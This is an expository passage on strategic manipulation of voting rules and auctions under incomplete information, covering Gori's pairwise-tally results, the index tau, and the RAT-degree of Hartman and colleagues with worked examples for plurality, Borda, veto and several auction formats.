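The proof for three alternatives starts from the fact that different sets of ballots can produce the same pairwise tallies. A voter who ranks a, b, c and one who ranks c, b, a cancel out in every pairwise contest. So do a voter who ranks b, c, a and one who ranks a, c, b. Replacing the first pair of ballots with the second therefore changes no tally. Gori shows that if no two voters hold opposite rankings, the tallies determine how many voters hold each ranking.

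On profiles without opposite rankings, someone who knows the tallies knows the other ballots except for who cast which, and that doesn't matter under an anonymous rule. She can therefore work out the result of any lie, so a rule that is immune to her must be strategyproof on these profiles. Gori proves that a Pareto optimal rule that is strategyproof on them has a dictator there. He starts with two voters and adds others by induction, as in the proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in the first section. A dictator contradicts anonymity, so no such rule exists.

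His main example uses STV, also called instant runoff when it elects a single winner. There are five voters, and voter 1 ranks a, b, c. She knows that, among the other four, one prefers a to b, one prefers a to c and two prefer b to c. Only three combinations of ballots fit these numbers.

| The other four ballots | Voter 1 tells the truth: a, b, c | Voter 1 lies: b, c, a |
|---|---|---|
| a, c, b; b, c, a; b, c, a; c, b, a | b wins | b wins |
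| a, b, c; b, c, a; c, b, a; c, b, a | c wins | b wins |
| b, a, c; b, c, a; c, a, b; c, b, a | b wins | b wins |

In the middle row, an honest vote gives a and c two first places each and b one. The rule eliminates b, whose ballot goes to c, and c wins three to two. If voter 1 puts b first instead, a has the fewest first places and is eliminated. The ballot a, b, c then goes to b, who wins three to two. By lying, voter 1 gets her second choice, b, in all three cases, whereas voting honestly sometimes gets her c, her last choice.

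Some tallies give her no such opportunity. Suppose two of the other four prefer a to b and the remaining numbers stay the same. The others' ballots might then be a, b, c; b, c, a; c, a, b; and c, b, a, in which case putting b first again elects b instead of c. But they might also be a, c, b; b, c, a; b, c, a; and c, a, b. An honest ballot would then elect a, her favourite, and putting b first would elect b. She therefore has no safe manipulation with this information. Nurmi thought that manipulating this rule typically takes knowledge of the entire profile, and Gori's examples show that this is true at some profiles and false at others.

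Gori's 2019 draft left open whether dropping anonymity would help. Gori's 2021 article shows that it does, since some non-dictatorial Pareto optimal rules are immune to manipulation by a voter who knows the pairwise tallies. Under full information, only dictatorships are immune. But with three or more alternatives, these rules have to treat voters unequally, which makes them unsuitable for most elections. With exactly three alternatives, they also fail to stop groups, because any Pareto optimal rule that is immune to coalitions who know the tallies is dictatorial.

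Lemma 20 of the article is wrong. Gori (2022), in *Corrigendum to "Manipulation of social choice functions under incomplete information"*, replaces it and discusses the effect on the article's other results, so those results are best read alongside the corrigendum. The STV examples do not depend on the lemma, because they can be checked by counting ballots.

### Approximate tallies and the index τ

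Real polls have margins of error, so Gori also considers voters who know the tallies only roughly. For each pair of candidates, such a voter knows only that the tally among the other voters is one of t consecutive numbers. With n voters in total, each tally lies between 0 and n − 1, so she knows every tally exactly if t = 1 and nothing about them if t = n.

His index τ is the largest t at which some voter still has a safe manipulation, or 0 if no voter has one even at t = 1. A higher τ means that a manipulator needs less precise information, so the rule is easier to manipulate. Gori's theorem implies that τ is at least 1 for every anonymous and Pareto optimal rule with three or more alternatives.

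Gori computed τ for five voters and three candidates, with ties broken alphabetically:

| Rule | τ |
|---|---|
| Borda | 3 |
| Simpson | 3 |
| STV (instant runoff) | 2 |
| Plurality | 2 |
| Veto (negative plurality) | 2 |

A Borda manipulator can need very little information when t = 3. Suppose there are five voters, and voter 1 ranks a, b, c but considers reporting a, c, b, which takes a point from b and gives it to c. She knows only that at least two of the other four voters prefer a to c, and that at least two prefer b to c. Candidate c therefore gets at most four points from the others, and at most five after the lie. Since the five voters give out 15 points in total, c can at best reach a three-way tie, which a wins by alphabetical tie-breaking. Because c cannot win, taking a point from b can only help a.

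The lie sometimes succeeds. Suppose the other four ballots are a, b, c; b, a, c; b, a, c; and c, b, a. If voter 1 votes honestly, b beats a by seven points to six. If she lies, both get six and a wins the tie. She only needs to know that c is fairly weak, not how a and b compare among the others.

Under STV, a lie can still be safe when t = 2. Suppose voter 1 again ranks a, b, c. She knows that three or four of the others prefer a to b, at most one prefers a to c, and one or two prefer b to c. Six combinations of the others' ballots fit this information, and in all six an honest ballot elects c, her last choice, so reporting b, c, a cannot hurt her. The lie elects b if the others' ballots are a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b twice. It changes nothing in the other five cases.

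Gori was surprised that none of the five rules resists a manipulator at t = 2. His index is a rigorous answer to Kelly's complaint about Nurmi's degrees, but he presents the values as preliminary, and they cover a single small electorate. The results may also depend on the choice of scale. Of the five rules, only Borda and Simpson choose a winner from the pairwise tallies alone, and they are also the two easiest to manipulate as measured by τ. Plurality might look easier to manipulate on a scale based on first-place totals.

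### Rules that allow ties

All the results so far, apart from some of Veselova's, assume that the rule breaks ties in a fixed order. If the rule returns all the tied winners instead, a voter has to compare sets of candidates. *Manipulation of positional social choice correspondences under incomplete information* (Berzi, Bubboloni and Gori, 2025) mostly uses Kelly's strict criterion, under which a voter considers one set better than a different set only if she likes every member of the first at least as much as every member of the second. If she ranks a, b, c, she prefers {a} to {a, b} but cannot compare {b} with {a, c}. She lies only if lying gives the same set or a better one in every case her information allows, and a better one in at least one case.

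Although this makes lying harder to justify, Berzi and colleagues find that the manipulator usually needs to know only which candidates would win if she voted honestly. The Borda count offers her a safe manipulation whenever there are at least three candidates. So does every positional rule that gives more points for first place than for second, if there are also at least four voters. The proof again swaps two neighbouring candidates whom she prefers to the winner.

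Plurality with two or three voters is an exception: it is strategyproof by this criterion even under full information. When three voters have three different favourites, all three candidates tie. A voter who switches to her second choice, b, changes the set of winners from {a, b, c} to {b}, and she cannot say whether that is an improvement.

Whether veto is immune to a voter who knows the winners depends on the number of voters. Take three candidates and suppose that an honest ballot from voter 1, who ranks them a, b, c, leaves a and b tied for the win. If she vetoes b instead of c, a wins alone, provided that c is still behind. The lie fails only if c had exactly one more veto than each of the others under the honest ballot, because c then ties with a. This can happen only when the number of voters is one more than a multiple of three. With three candidates, veto is therefore immune if the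 number of voters is 4, 7, 10 and so on, and manipulable otherwise. If ties are broken alphabetically, it is immune for any electorate of four or more. A voter who sees a published tie learns that two scores are equal, which she cannot learn from the name of a single winner.

With four or more candidates, a voter who knows only the winners cannot manipulate veto, however many voters there are. A voter with full information still can if there are at least m − 1 voters, where m is the number of candidates. This immunity is partly due to Kelly's criterion. Suppose a, b and c are tied and voter 1, who ranks a, b, c, d, can shift her veto from d to c and reduce the winners to a and b. Most people would call this an improvement, but Kelly's criterion cannot compare the two sets, because b is in the new set and a, whom she prefers to b, is in the old one. Under Fishburn's less strict criterion,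 dropping the worst of the tied candidates counts as a gain. Berzi and colleagues show that a voter who knows only the winners can then manipulate veto, unless the number of voters is one more than a multiple of m. The December 2025 revision of *Manipulation of social choice correspondences under incomplete information* (Berzi, Bubboloni and Gori, 2025) adds an analysis of the Copeland rule.

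## Counting the participants whose reports must be known

A poll gives a voter a little information about everybody, while a few friends who tell her how they will vote give her a lot of information about themselves and none about anyone else. The RAT-degree grades mechanisms by how many people a manipulator must know about in this second way. "RAT" stands for *risk-avoiding truthful*, a condition from research on how to divide a cake.

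### Honesty when cutting a cake

In a familiar method of sharing a cake between two people, one cuts it and the other chooses a piece. Bu, Song and Tao (2021) treat this as a mechanism in *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms*, where both people report how much they value each part of the cake. The mechanism cuts the cake into two pieces that the cutter values equally, according to her report, and gives the chooser whichever piece he values more.

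The cutter can sometimes gain by lying, but the chooser cannot, because he has no influence over the cut. Suppose the cutter likes every part of the cake equally, so an honest report puts the cut in the middle, and the chooser cares only about some icing at the left end. If she knows this, she can pretend to value the left end more than she does. The cut then moves to a quarter of the way along, he takes the small piece with the icing, and she keeps three quarters of the cake. But if she is wrong about him and he prefers the right-hand piece, she gets only a quarter, when an honest report would have guaranteed her half.

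A cautious cutter who knows nothing about the chooser therefore has a good reason to be honest, even though the method is not strategyproof. Bu and colleagues studied this weaker protection because they had proved that no deterministic, strategyproof mechanism can guarantee each person an equal share by her own valuation, even with only two people.

They rejected two other ways of weakening strategyproofness. The first tolerates lies that bring only a small gain, but people would still have a reason to tell them. The second requires only that honesty be a *Nash equilibrium*, which means that nobody gains by lying while everyone else is honest. This requirement is no weaker than strategyproofness. Suppose a lie helps participant i when the others report P₋ᵢ. If those reports are the others' true preferences, i gains by lying while everyone else is honest, so honesty is not an equilibrium.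 This argument works for any mechanism in which every possible report could be somebody's true preferences, including ordinary voting rules.

Bu and colleagues instead changed what the manipulator knows and how she treats risk. As before, Tᵢ stands for participant i's true preferences, L for a lie and f for the mechanism. The symbol ≽ᵢ means that i likes the outcome on the left at least as much as the one on the right, and ≻ᵢ means that she strictly prefers it. A mechanism is risk-avoiding truthful, or RAT, if at least one of these statements holds for every participant i, all true preferences Tᵢ and every lie L:

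- f(Tᵢ, P₋ᵢ) ≽ᵢ f(L, P₋ᵢ) for every P₋ᵢ, so the lie never helps;
- f(Tᵢ, P₋ᵢ) ≻ᵢ f(L, P₋ᵢ) for some P₋ᵢ, so the lie can hurt.

If both statements are false, the lie sometimes helps and never hurts. A mechanism is therefore RAT exactly when someone who knows nothing about the others' reports has no safe manipulation. Bu and colleagues called this "risk-averse truthful". Hartman and colleagues changed "averse" to "avoiding" because the definition describes people who accept no risk, whereas a risk-averse person in the usual economic sense will take a small risk for a large enough reward.

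For some tasks, even this much protection is impossible. *Non-Obvious Manipulability in Additively Separable and Fractional Hedonic Games* (2025) studies how to sort people into groups when each person rates every other with a positive or negative number for how much she wants to be with them. With two people, a mechanism that always achieves some positive fraction of the highest possible total welfare must put them together if their numbers add up to more than zero and keep them apart if the sum is negative.

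Suppose one of them mildly dislikes the other (−0.1), who likes her (0.5). If she is honest, the sum is 0.4 and they end up together. If she reports −1, the sum is −0.5 and they stay apart, which she prefers. Exaggerating her dislike can never bring them together when honesty would have kept them apart. She can work this out without knowing the other person's number, so no such mechanism is RAT.

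### From knowing nobody to knowing everybody

RAT concerns a manipulator who knows none of the others' reports, and strategyproofness concerns one who knows them all. Hartman and colleagues fill in the steps between. Let K be a set of k other participants whose reports i knows, and let P_K be those reports. Let P_U be the reports of everyone else. A lie L is a safe manipulation for i, given K and P_K, if

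- f(L, P_K, P_U) ≽ᵢ f(Tᵢ, P_K, P_U) for every P_U, and
- f(L, P_K, P_U) ≻ᵢ f(Tᵢ, P_K, P_U) for at least one P_U.

In the earlier model, her information set contains every combination of reports that agrees with P_K. She knows the reports in P_K exactly but cannot rule out any report by the other participants, even by inference from the reports she knows. Yoshimura (2026) points out in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* that the definition requires no beliefs or probabilities for the unknown reports.

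The RAT-degree is the smallest k from 0 to n − 1 for which *some* participant with *some* true preferences has a safe manipulation, given *some* set K of k other participants and *some* reports P_K. If there is no such k, the degree is n.

The three-voter Borda election in the first section has degree 1, because no voter can manipulate safely without knowing another ballot, but voter 1 could when she knew one. Cutting and choosing a cake also has degree 1, since the cutter needs to know the chooser's preferences to manipulate safely. But the cutter then knows the preferences of every other participant, while voter 1 still did not know how the third voter would vote. A degree therefore has to be interpreted relative to the number of participants.

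The smallest such k is a fair description of a mechanism because if safe manipulations exist for someone who knows two others' reports, they also exist for someone who knows three, and likewise for larger numbers. Learning another report is a case of the finer information discussed earlier, which cannot remove all of a mechanism's safe manipulations. If L is a safe manipulation that helps i at some combination of the unknown reports, it is still safe and still helps at that combination after she learns that one more participant's report is the one in it.

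We can therefore prove that the degree is d by showing that no participant who knows the reports of d − 1 others has a safe manipulation, and that some participant who knows the reports of d others has one.

A mechanism has degree 0, the lowest, if some participant can safely manipulate it while knowing nothing about the others. Any mechanism with degree at least 1 is RAT. A mechanism with degree n, the highest, is strategyproof, because a lie that helps against fully known reports is a safe manipulation. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every onto, non-dictatorial voting rule with three or more alternatives has degree at most n − 1. The theorem does not determine where between 0 and n − 1 a particular rule falls.

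### Four auctions

Auctions provide simple examples across the whole range of the scale. A seller offers one good, and n bidders submit sealed bids. The highest bidder wins. Her gain is the value she puts on the good minus the price she pays, and every other bidder's gain is zero. An honest bidder bids exactly her value. Hartman and colleagues compare four ways of setting the price.

| Auction | What the winner pays | RAT-degree |
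|---|---|---|
| First-price | her own bid | 0 |
| First-price with a discount | a fixed percentage of her own bid, below 100 | 1 |
| Average of first and second price | a weighted average of her own bid and the highest rival bid | n − 1 |
| Second-price | the highest rival bid | n |

In a first-price auction, an honest bidder never gains anything, because if she wins, she pays what the good is worth to her. Suppose she values it at 80 and bids 70. She gains 10 if she wins and nothing if she loses, so she never does worse than by bidding honestly. She needs no information about her rivals to see this, so the degree is 0.

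If the winner gets a discount and pays only 80 per cent of her bid, an honest bidder has something to lose by lying. A bidder who values the good at 80 and bids 80 pays 64 if she wins, so she gains 16. If she bids 70 instead, a rival may bid 75, and she loses that gain. If she bids 95 and all her rivals bid less than 80, she still wins but pays 76 instead of 64. Every other lie carries one of these two risks, so a bidder who knows nothing about her rivals' bids has no safe manipulation.

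Knowing a single rival's bid can change this. Suppose she learns that one rival will bid 90. An honest bid of 80 would then certainly lose. If she bids 95 and wins, she pays 76 and gains 4. If another rival, whose bid she doesn't know, bids more than 95, she gets nothing, as she would have with an honest bid. Bidding 95 is therefore a safe manipulation, and the degree is 1. In general, if the discount is a fraction t of the bid and her value is v, she has a safe manipulation whenever she knows of a rival bid between v and v/(1 − t). Here that range is from 80 to 100.

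This lie is an overbid. Bidders usually manipulate a first-price auction by underbidding, which remains risky in the discounted auction as long as even one rival's bid is unknown. If a known rival has bid more than the bidder's value, underbidding cannot help her. Otherwise, the unknown rival may bid just enough to beat her underbid when an honest bid would have won. If bidders could only underbid, the discounted auction would have degree n − 1.

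The third auction sets the price at w × b + (1 − w) × m, where b is the winner's bid, m is the highest rival bid and w is a fixed number strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose w is one half. A bidder who values the good at 100 and faces a top rival bid of 60 pays 80 if she bids honestly and 65 if she bids 70. But if another rival, whose bid she does not know, bids 90, her bid of 70 loses. An honest bid would have won at a price of 95 and gained her 5.

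If the manipulator is missing even one rival's bid, every lie in this auction is either useless or risky. To prove this, let v be her value, b her false bid and m the highest of the n − 2 bids she knows. Ignoring ties, there are three cases.

- *m is higher than both v and b.* She loses whether she lies or not, so the lie cannot help.
- *b and m are both lower than v.* The unknown rival may bid more than both b and m but less than v. An honest bid would win at a price below v, and the lie loses.
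- *b is higher than both v and m.* The unknown rival may bid less than m, so that the lie wins. If m is higher than v, she pays an average of two numbers that are both above her value, when honesty would have cost her nothing. If m is lower than v, an honest bid would also have won, at a lower price.

So a bidder who knows only n − 2 of the other bids has no safe manipulation, and by monotonicity neither does one who knows fewer. If a bidder knows all n − 1 rival bids and they are all below her value, she can safely bid anything between the highest of them and her value, so the degree is n − 1.

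In a second-price auction, the manipulator's bid affects only whether she wins, because a winner pays the highest rival bid m whatever she bid herself. She wants to win when m is below her value and lose when m is above it, and an honest bid achieves this. She cannot gain by lying, even if she knows every other bid, so the auction is strategyproof and has degree n.

With two bidders, the discounted auction and the average auction both have degree 1. With ten bidders, their degrees are 1 and 9.

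Hartman and colleagues present the average auction as a possible compromise between the first-price and second-price auctions. The second-price auction is strategyproof but has practical drawbacks. For instance, it brings in less on average than a first-price auction if buyers are risk-averse. Hartman and colleagues add that the average auction earns the seller more than the second-price auction does. This is true for any given bids. With bids of 100 and 60, for example, the seller receives 80 instead of 60.

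But bidders may not submit the same bids in both auctions. According to the revenue equivalence theorem, the two auctions earn the same on average if the bidders are risk-neutral, draw their values independently from the same distribution, and bid in equilibrium. Bidders in the average auction then lower their bids enough to cancel the seller's advantage. The extra revenue depends on bidders being more cautious than that, for example by lying only when they have a safe manipulation. Hartman and colleagues suggest trying the auction in practice.

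### Refusing every risk

The average auction has degree n − 1 for any w strictly between 0 and 1, including w = 0.99, where it is almost a first-price auction. At w = 1 it is a first-price auction, and the degree drops to 0.

Suppose w = 0.99 and a bidder values the good at 100. The highest bid she knows of is 60, and she doesn't know one other bid. If that bid is below 60, she pays 99.60 by bidding honestly and gains 0.40. By bidding 70 she would pay 69.90 and gain 30.10. If the unknown bid is 90, she gains 0.10 by bidding honestly and nothing by bidding 70. A risk-avoiding bidder gives up a possible extra gain of almost 30 to avoid the risk of missing a gain of 0.10. Few real bidders would do this, so we can infer little from a high degree about how they would behave here.

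Hartman and colleagues defend their assumption in two ways. They first point to *zero-risk bias*, people's tendency to pay extra to remove a risk completely. They cite experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people give too little weight to probable outcomes compared with certain ones. But an honest bidder in an auction also faces uncertainty, because she doesn't know whether she will win. Honesty removes only the risk of doing worse than she would have by being honest, which is a much less tangible benefit than the sure gains in the experiments.

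Hartman and colleagues also argue that participants usually have no probabilities to work with. To calculate expected gains, a participant would have to assume a great deal about what the others want and how they will act. Someone who cannot tell a large risk from a small one may reasonably avoid both. They therefore distinguish this uncertainty from randomness in the mechanism itself, such as a lottery. A lottery's probabilities are known, so participants could weigh them in the ordinary way while still refusing any risk that comes from not knowing the other reports.

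The case for ignoring probabilities is weaker for auctions, where the scale gives its neatest results, than for cake-cutting. Bu and colleagues see no natural probability distribution over the ways people might value a cake, but they note that auction theorists typically assume one for bidders, for instance that a rival's value is equally likely to lie anywhere in some range. In the equal-weight auction, a bidder who values the good at 100 and thinks her only rival is equally likely to bid any amount from 0 to 100 expects to gain 25 by bidding honestly and about 33 by bidding 70.

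The size of the discount does not affect the degree either. A discount of 1 per cent raises it from 0 to 1, as a discount of 20 per cent does, although the honest winner with a value of 80 now gains only 0.80. Hartman and colleagues argue that even tiny amounts can change behaviour when the alternative is zero. They cite research by Kristina Shampanier and colleagues on free products, and the small charges for plastic bags that persuaded many shoppers to bring their own. Both examples concern a price that rises from zero, so they do not by themselves establish that a bidder would refuse a large possible gain to protect a tiny one.

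In one alternative that Hartman and colleagues propose, the measure still counts known participants, but a manipulator lies only if the lie is certain to help. Steven Brams, Michael Jones and Christian Klamler had earlier used such a condition for cake cutting. Bu and colleagues show that it protects less than RAT, because it permits lies that sometimes help and otherwise change nothing. Underbidding in a first-price auction is such a lie. It changes nothing if some rival bids very high, so a bidder can be certain that it will help only if she knows every rival bid. Under this measure, the first-price auction would therefore rise from degree 0 to n − 1.

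### Whose reports, and how much of them

A mechanism's degree depends on the situation most favourable to the manipulator. In their talk slides, *Degree of Truthfulness for Risk-Avoiding Agents*, Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao ask of a given number of known reports, "Does there exist a situation for which this number is sufficient?" They call this the worst case for the mechanism designer. A high degree is therefore a strong guarantee, at least against risk-avoiding manipulators. If a mechanism has degree d, nobody who knows fewer than d other reports has a safe manipulation, whatever she wants and whatever those reports are.

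A low degree is less informative, because the situation that produces it may be rare. In the discounted auction, the bidder with a value of 80 needs to know that a rival has bid between 80 and 100. If the discount is only 1 per cent, that range shrinks to between 80 and about 80.81, but the degree is still 1. Strategyproofness has the same weakness. Hartman and colleagues suggest developing average-case versions of the RAT-degree, as other researchers have done for strategyproofness.

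Hartman and colleagues also considered a stricter definition, which would require a safe manipulation given *every* set of k participants, or given *every* combination of reports they might submit, rather than given *some* set with *some* reports. They think such a measure would be less informative, because a lie that works in some cases often fails in others. For example, they write that the discounted auction's degree would rise from 1 to n − 1 if knowing any rival's bid had to be enough.

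The jump comes from requiring a safe manipulation for every possible bid. If all the rivals whose bids the manipulator knows will bid 0, she has no safe manipulation while even one other bid is unknown, because underbidding could lose her the good and overbidding could raise her price. Changing the set could not cause the jump, since the bidders are interchangeable and knowing about a rival bid of 90 is equally useful whichever rival makes it.

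The figure of n − 1 also assumes that the manipulator's own value can be chosen to suit the bids she learns about. Suppose instead that her value is fixed at 80 and a rival bids 200. She would have to pay more than 160 to win, so no lie can help her, even if she knows every bid. A still stricter definition that ruled out choosing her value would therefore give the discounted auction degree n, the same as a strategyproof one. It would also give almost any other mechanism degree n, because most have some profile at which a given participant cannot gain by lying. Requiring a profitable lie in only one situation avoids this problem, but the degree can then depend on a rare situation.

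Hartman and colleagues chose to count participants, but they also discuss counting bits, meaning the number of yes-or-no answers that a manipulator needs about the others' preferences. Bit counts are hard to compare across settings because reports take different forms. A ranking of three candidates takes three bits to write down, and a ranking of ten takes 22. The number of bits in a bid depends on how finely the auction divides money, and a description of how someone values a cake can be any length. Counting participants avoids these differences, so it can place an auction and a voting rule on the same scale.

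But it can also overstate how hard it is to get the necessary information. A manipulator in the average auction with 300 bidders needs 299 reports by this count, but she only has to know the highest rival bid, which an auctioneer who has opened the envelopes could tell her. Opinion polls can likewise reveal the totals for a whole electorate without identifying anyone's vote. A high RAT-degree protects a mechanism from people who learn the others' reports one at a time, but not necessarily from someone who receives a summary.

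The definition also assumes that the manipulator knows each of the k reports exactly. Hartman and colleagues acknowledge that people often know only roughly what someone else will report, but they leave this case for future work, partly because the degree can be hard to find even when the known reports are exact. In the discounted auction, rough knowledge is enough. If the bidder with a value of 80 is sure that some rival will bid more than 80, she knows that an honest bid will lose, so she can safely bid 95 in the hope of winning. She does not need to know which rival it is or the exact bid. In the average auction, by contrast, an underbidder has to be sure that no rival will bid between her false bid and her true value.

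Assuming exact knowledge is also more realistic when reports contain less. Few people could write down a friend's complete ranking of ten candidates, let alone the value a stranger puts on every part of a cake. Yoshimura argues that the assumption fits *tops-only* voting rules particularly well. These rules, which include plurality, use only each voter's first choice, so knowing a voter's report means knowing a single name. Voters often reveal their first choice in discussions or public declarations before an election, even when nobody knows how they rank the other candidates.

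## Positional voting rules on this scale

Suppose four voters choose among candidates a, b and c by plurality, and ties go to b first, then a, then c. This election has RAT-degree 2, because a voter needs to know two of the other three ballots before she can manipulate safely.

Knowing one ballot is never enough. If it is a vote for a, the two voters she knows nothing about may vote for b and c, which leaves the three candidates tied with one vote each and lets her ballot decide the election. Her favourite then wins if she votes honestly, and someone she likes less wins if she lies. The same can happen if the known vote is for b or c, or if she knows no ballots.

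Now suppose she prefers c to b and b to a, and she knows that two of the others will vote for a. Candidate c can get at most two votes, hers and the last voter's, and a wins a tie with c. Her favourite cannot win, so voting for b cannot leave her worse off than voting for c.

| The last voter votes for | She votes honestly for c | She votes for b |
|---|---|---|
| a | a wins | a wins |
| b | a wins | b wins the tie |
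| c | a wins the tie | a wins |

### Bounds for every positional rule

A positional rule with m candidates has a list of scores s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ sₘ, with s₁ < sₘ. Each voter gives sₘ points to her first choice, s₁ to her last, and the scores in between to the others in order. The scores are 0, …, 0, 1 for plurality and 0, 1, …, m − 1 for the Borda count. For veto, also called anti-plurality, they are 0, 1, …, 1.

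Hartman and colleagues prove two bounds on the RAT-degree of every positional rule with n voters and m ≥ 3 candidates. The degree is at least ⌊(n + 1)/m⌋ − 1, and it is at most ⌈n/2⌉ + 1 when n ≥ 2m, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 100 voters and four candidates, the degree is therefore between 24 and 51.

These bounds assume that nobody breaks ties, and that a voter ranks a tie between two candidates below a win for the one she prefers and above a win for the other. In the four-voter election, this raises the degree from 2 to 3. If two known ballots are for a and the last voter votes for c, an honest vote for c now produces a tie between a and c, and a vote for b loses that tie. No other pair of known ballots gives a voter a safe manipulation either. Hartman and colleagues also allow voters to abstain, so they don't need separate proofs for odd and even numbers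 of voters.

The lower bound comes from a balancing argument. Suppose one of the ballots a voter knows is a, b, c, d. Three voters she knows nothing about might cast its rotations: b, c, d, a; c, d, a, b; and d, a, b, c. Each candidate then appears once in every place on these four ballots, so together they give every candidate the same number of points. If all the known ballots are balanced in this way, knowing them does not help her. With 100 voters, 23 known ballots need 69 rotations, which leaves seven voters besides her.

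Any lie that changes the points gives some candidate y more points than some candidate x whom she prefers to y. She cannot rule out that one of the seven voters abstains and the other six put x and y in the top two places, three with x first and three with y first. Then x and y can be level, with the other two candidates too far behind for her ballot to make either of them win. In that case y wins if she lies, whereas x wins if she is honest, or ties with y if her honest ballot gives both the same score. Every such lie can therefore hurt someone who knows 23 ballots, so the degree is at least 24.

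For the upper bound, Hartman and colleagues look for known ballots that ensure a candidate cannot win. For example, with 100 voters and three candidates, suppose a voter who ranks a, b, c knows 51 of the other ballots, of which 50 rank b, a, c and one ranks a, b, c. Only 48 ballots remain besides her own, so c can get at most 48 first places, while b already has 50. Therefore c cannot win, even if the voter moves c up to second place.

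She can therefore report a, c, b. This moves points from b to c, who cannot win even with them, so it never hurts her. It helps her if the other 48 voters all rank a, b, c. In that case, if she votes honestly, a and b tie with 50 first places and 50 second places each. If she lies, candidate a wins alone.

This lie works whenever second place earns more than last place, which is true of every three-candidate positional rule except plurality. Under plurality, the same 51 ballots let a voter who ranks c, a, b manipulate safely. Her favourite can get at most 49 votes, and b has at least 50, so she risks nothing by voting for a. If the other 48 voters also vote for a, her vote turns a one-vote win for b into a tie.

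With more candidates, a rule may treat the first two places alike and the last two places alike. 2-approval with four candidates does this by giving one point to each of a voter's top two. If a voter ranks a, b, c, d and knows that 51 of the other 99 voters will approve both a and b, she knows that neither c nor d can win. She can therefore safely approve a and c instead of a and b, which elects a if a and b would otherwise have tied.

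### Plurality near n/2, veto near n/m

Plurality has a high degree because a lie that could help the voter is safe only when her favourite can no longer win. Suppose her favourite, c, can still win, and she considers voting for b. Suppose also that she and all the voters whose ballots she does not know first vote for c, so that c wins, and then switch to b one at a time. If one of these switches makes c lose, it could be hers, because plurality ignores who cast which ballot, so her lie can hurt her. If none of them does, b cannot win even with all those votes, and voting for b is pointless.

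A voter who knows fewer than half of all the ballots can never be sure that her favourite cannot win, because the remaining ballots, including her own, are a majority. With 100 voters and a fixed tie-break, plurality therefore has degree at least 50. Its degree is exactly 50, which also follows from Yoshimura's theorem on a wider class of rules that always elect a candidate with more than half of the first places. When ties are outcomes, the degree is 51, because even if a voter knows of 50 votes for one rival, her favourite can still tie with that rival.

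Neither figure depends on the number of candidates. But knowing 51 ballots is often not enough. If those ballots give three candidates 17 votes each, the 48 other voters can still elect any of the three, and the voter has no safe manipulation.

Under veto, a safe lie requires less knowledge, because the voter only has to be sure that her last choice cannot win. Suppose there are four candidates and she ranks them a, b, c, d. She knows that 26 of the other 99 voters will veto d. She and the remaining voters have 74 vetoes between them. For d to win or tie, a, b and c would need at least 26 vetoes each, or 78 in all. So d cannot win, and she can safely veto c instead. Hartman and colleagues use this argument to derive an upper bound of ⌈n/m⌉ + 1 for veto. For 100 voters and four candidates, this bound and the general lower bound put the degree between 24 and 26.

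With a fixed tie-break, the degree is exactly 25. Suppose d loses all ties and the voter knows of 25 vetoes against d. Then d could win only if the other three candidates had at least 26 vetoes each, but only 75 remain, so she can again veto c safely. If she knows only 24 ballots, she cannot rule out that the other 99 voters cast 24 vetoes against c, 24 against d, 25 against a and 26 against b. In that case, vetoing c would elect d, while an honest veto of d would elect c. Vetoing a or b carries the same kind of risk.

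The manipulator needs to know fewer ballots when there are more candidates. With 100 voters and ten candidates, knowing ten vetoes against her last choice is enough. Similarly, in committee elections, *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (Sinay and Gonen, 2026) shows that under proportional approval voting with n voters and k seats, knowing ⌈n/k⌉ ballots can permit a safe manipulation.

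Plurality and veto already differ with four voters and three candidates. With the same tie-break as before, the degree is 2 under plurality but 1 under veto. A voter who ranks a, b, c and knows that another voter is vetoing c can safely veto b.

### The Borda count

How many last places put a candidate out of the race depends on the scores. Let A be the average of the m − 1 highest scores and B the average of the m − 1 lowest. If k known voters rank d last, each of them gives d a score of s₁ and gives the other candidates A on average. The remaining n − k voters help d most by ranking d first. Each of them then gives d a score of sₘ and the others B on average. Candidate d is certain to lose if k(A − s₁) is greater than (n − k)(sₘ − B), or equivalently if

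k/n > (sₘ − B) / [(sₘ − B) + (A − s₁)].

Hartman and colleagues' lemma for general scores uses this condition. If second-to-last place earns more than last place, a voter who knows that number of ballots may be able to manipulate safely by swapping the last two candidates in her ranking.

For veto, A is 1 and B is (m − 2)/(m − 1), so the fraction is 1/m. For the Borda count, A is m/2 and B is (m − 2)/2, so both terms in the denominator are m/2 and the fraction is one half for any number of candidates. The lemma therefore adds nothing to the general upper bound for Borda. With 100 voters and four candidates, Hartman and colleagues narrow Borda's degree only to the range from 24 to 51.

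Kondratev and Nesterov (2018), in *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules*, calculate the same fraction for a different purpose. They ask how large a group must be to block a candidate by ranking that candidate last. With four candidates, the group must contain more than a quarter of the voters under veto, half under Borda and three quarters under plurality. The plurality figure is higher than its RAT-degree would suggest because the group may split its first-place votes among the other three candidates. The RAT-degree depends on the known ballots that suit the manipulator best, and under plurality a bare majority voting for the same rival can block a candidate.

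A better way of balancing the known ballots closes most of the gap for Borda. The general argument uses m − 1 rotations to cancel each known ballot, but under Borda one reversed ballot is enough. For example, the rankings abcd and dcba together give every candidate three points. If a voter knows 48 of the other 99 ballots, 48 of the 51 unknown ballots could be their reversals, which leaves three unknown ballots that aren't needed for balancing.

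Suppose she prefers x to y, but her lie ranks y above x. Call the other two candidates z and w. The last three voters may rank x, y, z, w; x, y, w, z; and y, z, x, w. These ballots give x and y seven points each, z three and w one. Her ballot adds at most three points to any candidate, so only x or y can win. If she votes honestly, x wins, but if she lies, y wins. She therefore has no safe manipulation, and Borda's degree is at least 49.

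It is also at most 50. Suppose a voter who ranks a, b, c, d knows that 50 others will rank d last, and she considers swapping c and d. Candidate d can then get at most three points from each of the 49 remaining voters and one from her, or 148 in all. The 100 ballots give out 600 points, an average of 150 per candidate, so d cannot win and she can safely take a point from c. If 25 of the known ballots rank the candidates a, c, b, d and the other 25 rank them c, a, b, d, either a or c could still win, and that point may decide which.

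| Rule, with 100 voters and four candidates | RAT-degree if ties are outcomes | RAT-degree with a fixed tie-break |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 51 | 50 |
| Borda | 49 or 50 | 49 or 50 |
| Veto | 24 to 26 | 25 |

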